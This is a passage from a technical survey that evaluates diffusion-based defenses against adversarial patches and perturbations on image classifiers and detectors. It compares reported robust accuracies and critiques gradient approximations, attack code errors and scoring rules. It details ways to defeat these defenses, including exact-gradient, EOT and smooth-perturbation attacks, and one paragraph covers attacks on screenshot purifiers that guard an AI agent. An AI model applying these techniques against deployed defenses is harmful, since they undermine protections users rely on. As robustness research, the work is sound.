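| Handwritten prompts | 87.3 | 77.9 | 68.2 | 70.3 | 47.8 |
| Empty prompts | 89.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 | 71.1 | 47.0 |

Restoration added four to six points in every column. Kang and colleagues attribute the gain to recovering hidden parts of the image, and they add that the longer denoising chain makes the defense more random and so harder to attack adaptively. These numbers support only the first explanation. If randomness were hindering the attacker, restoration should help most under AdvP and LaVAN, the two adaptive attacks, but it helped about as much on clean images.

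Compared with handwritten prompts, prompt tuning raised DIFFender's accuracy by 10.4 points under AdvP and by 3.7 to 5.7 points under the other attacks. The larger gain under AdvP is expected, since all eight tuning images carried AdvP patches. DIFFender ranked first under AdvP only with this tuning. With handwritten prompts, it scored 77.9%, below SAC's 84.2%.

Patch size mattered more than any of these parts. When patches covered 15% of the image, three times the size of those in the tuning images, robust accuracy was only 56.6%. A square patch of that size is 39% as wide as the image and can hide most of the object, so even a defense that located it perfectly would lose some accuracy. This result doesn't show how much of the loss came from missing content and how much from poor masks.

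### DiffPAD's adaptive test

Fu and colleagues also used Inception V3 and 512 correctly classified images for their adaptive test. Averaged over three runs, DiffPAD's accuracy was 94.1% on clean images, 90.0% under AdvP and 88.3% under LaVAN. They compared these results with DIFFender's 88.3% under AdvP and 71.9% under LaVAN, and concluded that DiffPAD was more robust, probably because it locates patches more precisely.

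The comparison is only approximate. Fu and colleagues couldn't run DIFFender, so they copied its results, and those of every other defense in the table, from Kang and colleagues' paper. They drew their own 512 images from a different pool, a set of 1,000 that covers all the ImageNet categories. With 512 images, an accuracy of about 90% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the 1.7-point lead under AdvP could easily come from the choice of images. The 16.4-point lead under LaVAN is too large for that, but the two teams also attacked their defenses in different ways, which could account for it.

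Fu and colleagues computed the attacker's gradients as if DiffPAD returned the clean image unchanged. To see what this leaves out, write DiffPAD's output as

z = x + M̂ ⊙ (r − x)

where x is the patched image, r is the repainted content and M̂ is the estimated mask, with 1 where DiffPAD repaints. If the attacker changes the image by a small amount dx, and one treats the mask as a smooth quantity, the product rule gives

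dz = (1 − M̂) ⊙ dx + M̂ ⊙ dr + (r − x) ⊙ dM̂

The first term covers pixels outside the mask, where the output follows the input. The second describes how the repainted content responds to the change. The third describes how the mask responds, and an attacker needs this term to escape localization. Suppose a patch pixel has the value 0.9 and DiffPAD repaints it as 0.3. If a change to the patch lowered the mask by 0.1 at that pixel, the classifier's input would move by 0.06 toward the attacker's value of 0.9.

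The identity approximation replaces all three terms with dz = dx, so the gradient contains no information about the mask. The attacker can still get past localization by luck, when a step taken for other reasons happens to worsen the mask. An attack on DIFFender that passes gradients through the threshold can get some information about the mask if it also differentiates the rest of the localization stage. The test of DiffPAD was therefore probably easier to pass than the test of DIFFender.

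### Why DiffPure scored 75% in one test and 10% in another

Most of Fu and colleagues' results come from non-adaptive tests. They ran AdvP and LaVAN for 500 steps on two modern classifiers, ConvNeXt and Swin-V2. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026), which proposes another patch defense, describes the non-adaptive attacker as weaker but more realistic, since many attackers won't know what defense a system uses.

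| Defense | ConvNeXt, clean | ConvNeXt, AdvP | ConvNeXt, LaVAN | Swin-V2, clean | Swin-V2, AdvP | Swin-V2, LaVAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 83.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| JPEG compression | 77.3 | 74.9 | 73.9 | 77.0 | 74.9 | 74.3 |
| DiffPure | 76.4 | 74.3 | 74.5 | 76.9 | 75.7 | 75.3 |
| Jedi | 82.2 | 80.3 | 80.8 | 81.3 | 79.5 | 79.4 |
| SAC | 80.6 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 81.5 | 81.1 | 80.8 |
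| DiffPAD | 82.3 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 81.4 |

DiffPure, which usually leaves a patch visible, had an accuracy of 74% to 76% here, compared with 10.5% and 15.2% in Kang and colleagues' adaptive tests.

This is probably because a patch made for an undefended classifier depends on exact pixel values. DiffPure blurs and redraws the whole image, which leaves the patch recognizable but removes the fine pattern that misled the classifier. JPEG compression works almost as well without a diffusion model. An adaptive attacker includes the cleaning step in the optimization to find a pattern that still misleads the classifier after cleaning. Such patterns exist because DiffPure and JPEG compression leave most of the patch in the image, and BPDA finds them.

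The two tests also differ in that Fu and colleagues used newer classifiers and didn't start from 100% accuracy. But the choice of classifier can't explain much of a gap of more than 50 points, because Swin-S is closely related to Swin-V2, and DiffPure kept only 18.4% of the images under AdvP with Swin-S in Kang and colleagues' adaptive test.

JPEG compression came within nine points of DiffPAD in the non-adaptive tests, then fell to 0.4% under an adaptive AdvP attack. A score of 82% against patches not designed to defeat the defense is therefore compatible with almost any level of real robustness, so the case for DiffPAD depends on the BPDA test.

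DiffPAD's ablations also used only non-adaptive attacks. They showed that repainting adds little, and under LaVAN with Swin-V2, accuracy was slightly higher without it (82.1%) than with it (81.4%). Using an older method instead of the formula that ties the restored image to the small one changed accuracy by at most half a point. Fu and colleagues say the extra randomness from repainting should help against adaptive attacks, but the ablation didn't test this.

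### Stickers that beat the gradient attacks

RHDE was the least sophisticated attack in Kang and colleagues' own table, but it did the most damage to DIFFender. It only moves an ordinary sticker around and, in this test, was not adapted to the defense. It brought DIFFender down to 53.5% on Inception V3, while the adaptive attacks, which could set every pixel in the patch, left it at 88.3% and 71.9%.

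A black-box attack that does better than a white-box one is a symptom of gradient masking, so bad gradients are a plausible explanation. The pattern across defenses supports this. AdvP did far more damage than RHDE to JPEG compression and DiffPure, which the identity function approximates tolerably well near the patch. RHDE did more damage than either gradient attack to SAC and DIFFender, which cut the patch out.

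But the table doesn't prove that the gradients were bad, because the attacks also used different patches. RHDE uses stickers with irregular outlines and everyday designs and chooses where to put them, while AdvP and LaVAN put noisy patterns in random places. SAC's accuracy under RHDE was 41.0%, barely above the undefended classifier's 39.8%, so it evidently missed most of the stickers, perhaps because cartoon stickers don't resemble the patches it was trained on. DIFFender may have the same problem to a lesser degree, since it recovered less than a quarter of the accuracy lost to the stickers.

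Both explanations may be partly true. Either way, a real attacker can choose the strongest attack, so DIFFender's robust accuracy on Inception V3 is at most 53.5% against an attacker who can use stickers like these. The 88.3% figure applies only to AdvP.

### An outside benchmark on object detectors

Developers choose their own attacks, images and settings, which makes results hard to compare. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore tested eleven defenses, including DIFFender but not DiffPAD, under common conditions. They trained 94 patches with 13 attack methods on 11 detectors and produced 94,000 test images. Most of the patches are for hiding attacks, which stop a detector from finding people. The main tests were non-adaptive.

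DIFFender's released code was incomplete, so *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* tested a reconstruction. According to its supplement, the researchers rebuilt the defense as faithfully as they could from the DIFFender paper and the available code. Some of the weaknesses they found may therefore not exist in the original.

The score is average precision (AP) for detecting people, from 0 to 100. A detected box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half. For hiding attacks, a higher AP means a better defense. One caption in the supplement gives the opposite rule, which applies only to attacks that make a detector report people who aren't there. The last column of the table is for T-SEA, a hiding attack designed to transfer between detectors.

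| Defense | Clean images | Hiding attacks, average | T-SEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.70 | 30.74 | not given |
| NutNet | 89.41 | 76.53 | 81.94 |
| PAD | 91.41 | 76.12 | 79.85 |
| NAPGuard | 92.68 | 75.94 | 78.54 |
| LGS | 86.64 | 71.58 | 67.30 |
| Adyolo | 92.69 | 63.12 | 67.21 |
| SAC | 92.70 | 60.88 | 48.89 |
| Jedi | 87.86 | 58.85 | 62.98 |
| Zmask | 90.99 | 56.71 | 73.35 |
| DIFFender | 86.55 | 56.23 | 57.35 |

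DIFFender had the lowest average under attack and hurt performance on clean images the most. It still helped a great deal compared with no defense, but not on every detector. On YOLOv7, which resists patches fairly well undefended, AP under attack fell from 65.14 without a defense to 56.53 with DIFFender. SAC, Jedi and LGS all had a higher average than DIFFender in this benchmark, although DIFFender had beaten them under every attack in Kang and colleagues' tests.

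DIFFender's main problem seems to be locating the patches. Zheng and colleagues measured the overlap between masks and patches as intersection over union, pooled over all the images. DIFFender scored between 8% and 14% on five representative attacks, while NAPGuard reached 77% under T-SEA. A defense with low overlap can still work, because it can mask some background as well as the patch and still let the detector find the person. NutNet's overlap, for example, was only 18% under T-SEA. But DIFFender's AP was also low, so its masks probably missed much of the patches. Its worse performance on clean images and the pattern in its overlap scores suggest that the masks also covered a good deal of harmless background.

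Patch size may explain part of this. In Kang and colleagues' tests, a patch was about 14 cells wide on the compressed grid that DIFFender searches for patches. The benchmark images are 416 pixels wide, and a patch on a distant person is small. A patch 30 pixels wide, the smallest in the tests of attacks that create false detections, would cover about four cells in each direction. Smoothing and thresholding can easily erase a region that small.

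DIFFender also did poorly against natural-looking patches. GNAP uses a generative network to create a patch that looks like a dog. DIFFender made detection worse under this attack, lowering AP from 73.48 to 67.51. DM-NAP makes its patches with Stable Diffusion, and AP under that attack was almost the same with DIFFender as without it. This fits the theory behind DIFFender, which relies on patches being unlike anything its diffusion model would generate. That assumption should fail for a patch made by a closely related model. The evidence is only suggestive, because both attacks were weak to begin with and DIFFender's masks were poor for the other patches too.

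Other defenses also gained little against these natural-looking patches. Zheng and colleagues used a statistical measure of the distance between sets of images and found that ordinary patches from different attacks resembled one another, while natural-looking ones were farther away. A defense that learns what typical patches look like will therefore tend to miss natural-looking ones. This difference was clearer than the one in fine detail, which researchers had previously blamed for being too similar to the surroundings. When Zheng and colleagues compared the frequencies in the two kinds of patches, they found little difference in the fine detail.

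DIFFender held up better in a separate T-SEA test that varied the number of patches. Its AP on YOLOv3 fell from 69.41 with one patch to 68.02 with three. Two certified defenses, which come with a mathematical guarantee for patches of limited size and number, had scores similar to DIFFender's with one or two patches. NutNet and NAPGuard stayed above 80 throughout.

### Does repainting matter?

Zheng and colleagues also tested each defense with the masked area filled with black, filled with gray, or inpainted. Black worked better than gray, while inpainting helped some defenses and hurt others. They concluded that the choice made little difference overall. They see no need for slow, accurate restoration, since the purpose is to remove the patch, not to recover the original pixels.

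This appears to contradict DIFFender's ablation, where restoration added four to six points on Inception V3, but the tasks differ. A classifier has to name the main object, and a patch can hide the part that identifies it. A detector looking for a person with a patch on the chest can still use the head, arms and legs. Under all four attacks, restoration also added 1.2 to 4.1 points less for Swin-S than for Inception V3. Fu and colleagues suggest that a transformer can more easily use the rest of the image when part of it is missing.

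The results also depend on mask quality. If a mask misses most of the patch, it makes little difference whether the defense fills the masked area with black or with realistic shirt fabric. The benchmark is therefore a weak test of DIFFender's repainting stage.

### Adaptive attacks in the benchmark

Zheng and colleagues repeated the developers' own adaptive attack where one had been described, as with DIFFender, SAC and NutNet, and designed new attacks for the other defenses. LGS looks for abrupt changes between pixels, so their attack favored smooth patches. They couldn't differentiate through the large segmentation model that PAD uses, so they made the patch match its surroundings instead.

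Adaptive attacks reportedly got past many of the defenses. SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD remained fairly robust. DIFFender lost less under attack than NutNet, but it started about 20 points lower, so it didn't necessarily protect more people.

Repeating the developers' attack is a useful way to check that a result holds on new data and with a new implementation, but it doesn't test whether the attack was strong enough. If BPDA gave Kang and colleagues a poor gradient, Zheng and colleagues would have had the same problem.

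Zheng and colleagues attribute DIFFender's resistance to the randomness of the diffusion model, "which complicates the training of adaptive attacks." Athalye and colleagues' term for this is a stochastic gradient. The randomness explains why the attacker's search failed, but a patch that fools the defended detector may still exist.

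## What did full-gradient attacks find in diffusion purification?

Diffusion purification has faced stronger tests than the patch defenses have. DiffPure looked more robust than most of its rivals when it appeared in 2022, but attackers at the time had only crude approximations of its gradients. Since 2023, several groups have attacked it with gradients that pass through the denoising chain, and its robust accuracy has fallen from above 70% to a little over 40%. All these results are for faint changes to the whole image, not patches. The figures are for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 unless otherwise stated.

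### Better gradients, lower accuracy

Lee and Kim produced the first large drop. They attacked 512 images with 200 steps of PGD, averaged the gradient over 20 random runs at each step (EOT), and repeated each experiment five times. DiffPure's chain of 100 network calls was too long for direct backpropagation, so they used a surrogate chain of 20 calls. They also attacked two other purifiers, GDMP and ADP. GDMP purifies an image four times in a row and steers each result back toward the input, a technique called guidance. ADP needs at most eight denoising steps, few enough for exact gradients.

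| Defense | Earlier gradient method | Robust accuracy | Lee and Kim's method | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint | 74.38% | Surrogate | 46.84% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.59% | Surrogate | 24.06% |
| ADP | BPDA | 66.91% | Exact | 33.48% |

A variant of DiffPure gives the clearest evidence that adjoint gradients made the defense look more robust than it was. The variant removes the noise in ten steps without adding any new noise, so the exact gradient fits in memory. Its robust accuracy was 70.47% when the attack used adjoint gradients and 35.96% when it used exact ones, with the same ten denoising steps in both cases.

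The attack weakens as the surrogate gets shorter. DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 50.12% with 10 calls instead of 20, and 62.93% with only 4. Even the four-call surrogate lowered accuracy more than the adjoint method did.

Better gradients also reversed some conclusions about how to design a purifier. Under BPDA, GDMP scored between 74% and 76% with or without guidance. Under the surrogate attack, it scored 38.44% without guidance, 24.06% with guidance that compared pixel values, and 6.88% with guidance that used SSIM, a measure of structural similarity. Guidance probably lowers the score because it pulls the purified image toward the attacked one, which brings back part of the attack.

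Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure made adversarially trained classifiers, which are trained on attacked images, more robust. In Lee and Kim's test, adding a diffusion purifier lowered one such classifier's score from 69.03% to 58.24%.

### Why the standard attack suite was the weaker test

Researchers usually measure robustness with AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that needs little tuning. Nie and colleagues had tested DiffPure with it. When Lee and Kim ran AutoAttack with their better gradients, DiffPure had 63.60% robust accuracy and ADP had 59.53%. Under plain PGD, those figures were 17 and 26 percentage points lower, respectively. The gap between the two attacks grew as the defense added more noise.

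Part of the difference may be due to the number of steps, since AutoAttack ran for 100 and PGD for 200. But AutoAttack also has a problem with random defenses. If a defense always gives the same answer, one error shows that the attack works and it can move on to the next image, but if the defense is random, that error may have been luck.

Diffusion purification adds random noise, so an image that fools the defense once may fail on the next run. Kang, Song and Li make this point in DiffAttack, and their attack therefore keeps modifying images that the classifier has already misread. Suppose an attacked image has a 20% chance of fooling the defense on each run. Over ten checks, the chance of at least one error is 89%, so an attack that stops at the first error will probably accept the image. When the evaluator then purifies it with fresh noise, the classifier still has an 80% chance of being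 right.

AutoAttack's optimizer, APGD, seems to be less of a problem. It adjusts its own step size and keeps the image with the highest loss it has found. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) re-evaluated DiffPure with exact gradients, saving the attacked images and scoring them separately over many purifications. DiffPure's accuracy was nearly the same under APGD (42.75%) as under ordinary PGD (41.76%).

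### Pushing the denoising off course

DiffAttack, which uses a second loss on the partly denoised images, lowered DiffPure's accuracy about as much as Lee and Kim's surrogate did. Kang, Song and Li compared DiffAttack with the adjoint attack. The ImageNet attacks were limited to perturbations of 4/255.

| Images and classifier | Clean | Adjoint attack | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 89.02% | 70.64% | 46.88% |
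| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 90.07% | 71.29% | 45.31% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 67.79% | 40.93% | 28.13% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 71.16% | 44.39% | 31.25% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 73.63% | 43.18% | 32.81% |

The second loss worked best when Kang, Song and Li applied it at noise levels spread evenly over the chain, and when both losses had equal weight. Accuracy under attack was 46.88% with equal weights, 54.69% when the second loss had a tenth of that weight, and 53.12% when it had ten times that weight.

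They also offer a theorem to explain why the second loss helps. Let q_t be the distribution of the attacked image after noising to level t, and q′_t the distribution of the partly denoised image at the same level. Then

D_TV(q_t, q′_t) ≤ ½ · √(E + C₁) + √(2 − 2·exp(−C₂·‖δ‖²)) + ε_re

D_TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. E measures the network's error on attacked images, δ is the attacker's change, ε_re is the reconstruction error on clean images, and C₁ and C₂ are positive numbers that depend on the noise schedule. The argument is that a large distance on the left forces E to be large, so pushing the two distributions apart makes the diffusion model an inaccurate model of natural images.

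At the attack strength in the experiments, the inequality cannot support this argument. If the attacker changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255, the second term is about 1.4 at t = 0.1. The distance on the left never exceeds 1, so the inequality holds even if the network makes no error. The case for the second loss therefore depends on the experiments.

Later experiments cast doubt on the benefit of DiffAttack's second loss. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, point out that DiffAttack still used the adjoint method against DiffPure, and Du and colleagues describe it the same way. When Kassis and colleagues gave the attack exact gradients, the second loss made no difference on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet with the DeiT-S classifier, it weakened the attack, leaving accuracy at 42.21%, compared with 32.81% without the loss. The loss may have helped originally because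 it made up for poor gradients.

Du and colleagues also ran DiffAttack's code and scored the resulting images with their own procedure. Accuracy was 55.49% when they purified each image once and 61.57% when they combined 50 purifications. Both are higher than the published accuracy of 46.88%, so the images fooled the defense less often than reported.

### What the attacker is changing

Kassis and colleagues' paper first appeared as *Unlocking The Potential of Adaptive Attacks on Diffusion-Based Purification*, and the machine learning conference NeurIPS published it in 2025. It begins with a theoretical argument against the usual explanation of why purification works, which is that a diffusion model can only produce natural-looking images close to its input, so it should be very unlikely to reproduce an attack. That explanation assumes the network estimates the distribution of natural images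 correctly for any input, but the network is itself a machine learning model, so an attacker can make its estimates wrong.

Let Q(x) be the probability that the classifier is wrong after purifying x, averaged over all the paths that denoising could take. Then

Q(x) = ∫ P(wrong | x̂_0) · p(path | x) d(path)

∇Q(x) = ∫ P(wrong | x̂_0) · ∇p(path | x) d(path)

Here x̂_0 is the purified image at the end of a path. The classifier's chance of misclassifying x̂_0 depends only on that image, so the attacker can raise Q only by making some paths more likely than others. Kassis and colleagues show that PGD with EOT estimates the gradient in the second line when it backpropagates through the whole defense. An ordinary attack with correct gradients therefore already changes which paths the diffusion model is likely to take, without a special loss.

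For example, suppose purification can produce only two images, A and B, and the classifier misclassifies A 10% of the time and B 80% of the time. If purification produces A in 90% of runs and B in the other 10%, the overall error rate is 17%. An attack that makes it produce B in 60% of runs raises the overall error rate to 52%, even though the error rate on each image stays the same.

Kassis and colleagues overstate this result when they say it invalidates the theoretical case for purification. The same two formulas would hold for any differentiable preprocessing with random noise, even preprocessing that was very hard to attack. They show that the attacker is optimizing the right quantity, but not how high the attacker can push it. They also don't show that the purified images are unnatural, because even a perfect diffusion model would produce different images for different inputs. The evidence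 that the attacks succeed comes from the experiments.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* maps how purifiers respond to small changes. The maps suggest that purification rarely restores the original image and more often weakens or redirects a perturbation.

### Mistakes in the attack code

A full-gradient attack computes exact gradients only if its code is correct. Kassis and colleagues inspected earlier attacks that used checkpointing, which reruns each denoising step during the backward pass, and report problems in all of them.

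One was a rounding error in the time t. To rerun a step, the code must give the network the same t as on the forward pass. The solver that many researchers use stores time in one number format, while the checkpointing code probably kept it in another, so the two values diverged over the chain. Kassis and colleagues found that on one CIFAR-10 image, at DiffPure's usual setting of t* = 0.1, the error in the gradient was as large as the gradient itself.

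*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduces an attack and argues that averaging gradients over all random runs can mislead an attacker, so it is better to concentrate on the vulnerable runs. Kassis and colleagues also found an error in the DiffHammer code, which stored images from a chain with small steps, then computed gradients as if the images came from a chain with larger steps. In DiffHammer's published tests, the supposedly exact attack did slightly worse against DiffPure than BPDA did in Kassis and colleagues' tests.

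With the code corrected, DiffHammer's selective method had little or no advantage over the standard attack. When Kassis and colleagues purified each image ten times and took a majority vote, the selective method reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 38.28%, versus 39.45% for the standard attack, a difference of three images out of 256. Against GDMP, the selective method was clearly weaker, leaving accuracy at 25.39% versus 16.8% for the standard attack.

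The most serious mistake affected defenses with guidance, where the input influences the result both as the starting point for denoising and through the guidance at every step. Earlier code ignored the effect through guidance. Guidance is often itself a gradient, so an attacker needs the derivative of a gradient, which standard software doesn't compute by default.

MimicDiffusion shows how much an incomplete gradient can inflate measured robustness. It generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only for guidance, so an attack that ignores guidance has no useful gradient. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 92.67%, but Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% under majority voting after restoring the missing derivatives. *TARO*, which presents a purifier that runs its own optimization, similarly warns that an attack on any defense of that type isn't truly white-box if it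 treats the inner gradient as a constant.

Kassis and colleagues also argue that the usual 10 to 20 random runs per step are too few. In their measurements, the variation between gradient estimates kept falling until about 64 runs. Small differences in how the graphics processor repeats the same calculation were a further problem, but their effect was negligible.

With the code corrected, the attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05% when the evaluator purified each finished image once, about the same as Lee and Kim had found with their surrogate. The corrected attack was therefore not much stronger than the best earlier ones in this setting, but it ran for only 10 steps, compared with Lee and Kim's 200. The corrections explain why *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, which also used exact gradients, had reported a much higher accuracy of 62.11%.

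### One error, or a majority of errors

An evaluator also has to decide what counts as a successful attack on a randomized defense. Suppose an attacked image fools the defense in 40% of runs. If the evaluator purifies the image once, the attack succeeds 40% of the time. If the evaluator purifies it ten times and counts any error as a success, the attack succeeds 99% of the time. If more than half of the ten runs must produce errors, it succeeds 17% of the time.

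Counting a single error as a successful attack makes sense when the attacker can keep submitting the same image, as with a spam filter. To counter this, Kassis and colleagues recommend purifying each image several times and taking a majority vote. The table shows their results under both rules, using ten purifications on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet. The last column covers a different kind of attack, which makes smooth changes and has no ℓ∞ limit. For CIFAR-10, the majority vote in that column uses 128 purifications.

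| Defense, images and classifier | Clean, majority vote | Any error counts | Majority vote | Majority vote, smooth attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 91.02% | 17.19% | 39.45% | 3.13% |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 92.19% | 7.03% | 16.8% | 0.39% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 77.02% | 12.11% | 29.69% | 0.00% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, DeiT-S | 77.34% | 21.09% | 32.81% | 0.00% |
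| GDMP, ImageNet, DeiT-S | 75.0% | 20.70% | 32.83% | 0.39% |

The "any error" column overstates the attack's strength. Kassis and colleagues checked for errors at every step, so an image could face 1,000 random purifications over 100 steps. If the classifier misread an image in only 0.5% of runs without any help from the attacker, that image would have a 99% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 runs.

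Majority voting gives a better comparison between gradient methods because a lucky run affects the result much less. Under this rule, DiffPure kept 72.27% with BPDA, 43.75% with a surrogate, and 39.45% with exact gradients. Most of the attack's improvement over BPDA therefore came from differentiating through some version of the denoising chain, and using exact gradients added about four points.

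### Smooth changes that survive the noise

Ordinary PGD can change each pixel independently, and noise easily hides the fine patterns that result. Kassis and colleagues therefore designed an attack that changes neighboring pixels together. They adapted it from UnMarker, a method for removing hidden watermarks from images.

The attack adds a change δ to the image and passes the result through a series of filters, each of which replaces a pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. An ordinary blur uses the same weights everywhere. Here every pixel has its own weights, and the attacker optimizes them together with δ to minimize

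ℓ(x_adv, y) + c · max( LPIPS(x, x_adv) − 0.05, 0 )

The first term is low when the defended classifier is wrong. LPIPS measures how different two images look, much like the third loss in DIFFender's prompt tuning. The second term is zero when this difference is below 0.05, a threshold that earlier work found keeps changes hard to notice. The attack discards any result above this threshold.

Smooth changes survive purification for much the same reason that patches do. At t* = 0.1, the noise on each pixel value is typically about 0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1. A change of 8/255 shrinks to about 0.06 on that scale, far below the noise. But if all the pixels in an 8 by 8 block change by the same amount, the noise in the block's average is only 0.04, which is smaller than the change.

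Under this attack DiffPure lost nearly all its accuracy, even with voting. The result isn't directly comparable with the ℓ∞ figures, because the attacker could change some pixels by much more than 8/255. Accuracy was only 0.78% even with an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure, so the loss may reflect how much an attacker can do within this LPIPS limit as well as a weakness specific to diffusion. The result does show that robustness to small ℓ∞ changes is little evidence of robustness to other changes that people barely notice.

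### How defenders responded

Lee and Kim proposed a stronger purifier in the same paper as their attack. Their gradual noise schedule purifies an image eight times. Out of 1,000 noise steps, it adds noise up to step 30 in the first four rounds, step 50 in the next two and step 125 in the last two. The defense combines ten such runs, so it needs 4,700 network calls per image, compared with 100 for DiffPure.

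On CIFAR-10, the new schedule raised robust accuracy from DiffPure's 46.84% to 55.82%, still about ten points below the 66.01% of an adversarially trained classifier of the same type. It also raised robust accuracy from 34.30% to 49.65% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and from 38.71% to 42.15% on ImageNet with perturbations limited to 4/255.

These figures are probably too high. Lee and Kim tried six surrogates and reported the most damaging one, which used three rounds and seven network calls. The real defense uses eight rounds and 470 calls per run, and their own DiffPure experiments had shown that very short surrogates make weak attacks. The ImageNet comparison looks especially uncertain, because Du and colleagues later measured only 22% for DiffPure with the same classifier and attack limit.

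*Purify++* (2023) proposes replacing DiffPure's diffusion model, which can use only low noise levels because the original image soon fades out. The replacement, variance-exploding diffusion, adds noise without fading the image. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it was about equally robust at nearly every noise level and did better than the older type at its best setting. However, digits on a plain background are much easier to restore than photographs. A newer diffusion model also didn't protect DiffPure from the smooth attack in *TARO*'s test, where the version that fell to 0.0% used a model called EDM.

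A third proposal was to make denoising more random. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, replace the usual denoising step with

x_(t−1) = √ᾱ_(t−1) · x̂_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_(t−1)) · z

The network estimates the clean image x̂_0, and the sampler then adds entirely new noise z to it. An ordinary sampler keeps some of the old noise, and the deterministic sampler DDIM keeps all of it. Robust accuracy under PGD with EOT rose steadily as Zhang and colleagues increased the share of new noise from 0 to 1. The chain had only five steps in both the attack and the defense, so a mismatch between a surrogate and the real chain can't explain the result. But more randomness also makes each gradient estimate noisier, so some of the gain could disappear if the attacker averaged more runs.

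Zhang and colleagues' complete defense, DiffAP, adds guidance at every second step. They report a robustness advantage of more than 20% under strong attack, with a tenth of the usual sampling steps. They dispute Lee and Kim's finding that guidance is harmful, arguing that guided and unguided purifiers work best at different settings. A convincing test of DiffAP would have to include the derivatives through the guidance, which Kassis and colleagues found missing in earlier attacks.

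*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* argues that purifiers resist attacks mainly through randomness and have little ability to remove perturbations. It proposes Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training, which adjusts adversarial perturbations to resemble Gaussian noise and adds them to the diffusion model's training images. The paper reports improvements across several datasets, samplers and attacks.

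The paper's measurements may be too optimistic, because they came from attack code that Kassis and colleagues later criticized. For standard DiffPure, the paper reported 56.25% when a single error in 20 purifications of the finished image counted as a failure. Kassis and colleagues repeated that test with corrected gradients and got 30.86%. They did not retest the adversarially trained diffusion model, so it is unclear how much of its advantage would remain.

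### Robust accuracy in the latest evaluations

Du and colleagues' May 2026 evaluation of DiffPure is the most careful under an ℓ∞ limit. They attacked 510 CIFAR-10 images for 100 steps with exact gradients, averaging over 20 random runs at each step. They then saved the finished images and estimated the classifier's average output over 50 new purifications of each. In a test with 60 images, this reduced the standard deviation between repeated attacks from 5.4 points to 1.7.

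The table compares results for DiffPure. All the rows use WideResNet-28-10 except the one for majority voting, which uses WideResNet-70-16.

| Evaluation | Gradient | Scoring | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | One purification | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | One purification | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | One purification | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Majority of 10 | 39.45% |
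| Du and colleagues | Exact | One purification | 43.53% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | Average of 50 | 41.76% |

Apart from the adjoint result, the figures are close, even though different teams produced them with different code. *ADBM* reports a similar 45.83% with exact gradients. With 256 to 512 images, the standard error is two to three points, so most of the differences could be due to chance. The best current estimate of DiffPure's robust accuracy in this setting is therefore about 42%, compared with 93% on clean images.

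DiffPure was weaker in some settings than in others. In Du and colleagues' tests, it kept 77.65% accuracy under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, which restricts the overall length of the change. A version with discrete denoising steps did worse, at 35.48% under the ℓ∞ attack. On ImageNet with a limit of 4/255, DiffPure scored 22% with ResNet-50 and 34% with WideResNet-50-2, though that test used only 100 images.

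The same evaluation shows that BPDA overestimated the robustness of these defenses. DiffPure's accuracy was 86.08% under BPDA with 20 random runs per step, more than twice its accuracy under exact gradients. An older purifier, which uses an energy-based model and 1,500 random update steps, scored 54.90% under BPDA in its developers' tests, but a slightly modified version scored 6.08% under exact gradients.

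BPDA nevertheless remains in use. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports that its new purifier is more robust than existing ones under BPDA attacks of 20 and 200 steps. *NADD* (2026) instead computes full gradients, which is feasible because its purifier has 38 denoising steps, and averages them over 20 random runs.

*Keep It Real* (2025) describes a small test with exact gradients on a purifier with nine denoising steps. The test started from 64 correctly classified images and took two days on two A100 processors. Estimated worst-case accuracy was 14.1% after 100 steps of PGD.

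*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) applies exact gradients to purifiers that clean screenshots of web pages before an AI agent acts on them. As a check, the researchers extended the attack to 180 steps on 20 pages, and accuracy fell by another 2.5 points for one purifier and 15 points for another. On ten pages, they also raised the limit on each pixel's change to 128/255, which is enough to turn any page a uniform gray. Accuracy with the two purifiers was still 30% and 35%. Unless the agent could do that well by guessing, the attack had not found the most damaging changes.

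## How much protection does randomness give?

Kang et al. and Fu et al. both expect the randomness of a long restoration chain to help against adaptive attacks. Their ablations can't confirm this, because leaving out restoration removes both the repainted content and the randomness. A cleaner comparison would keep the repainting but reuse the same noise on every run.

Randomness can hinder an attacker in two ways. It makes the gradients noisy while the attacker is searching for a patch, and it makes the outcome uncertain once the patch is finished, since the same patch may fool the defense on one run and fail on the next. The attacker can overcome noisy gradients with more computation, but still can't predict which noise the defense will draw next.

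### One patch, many runs

Suppose that a finished patch fools the defense on a share p of runs, and that each run draws its noise independently. An attacker who can try n times succeeds at least once with probability

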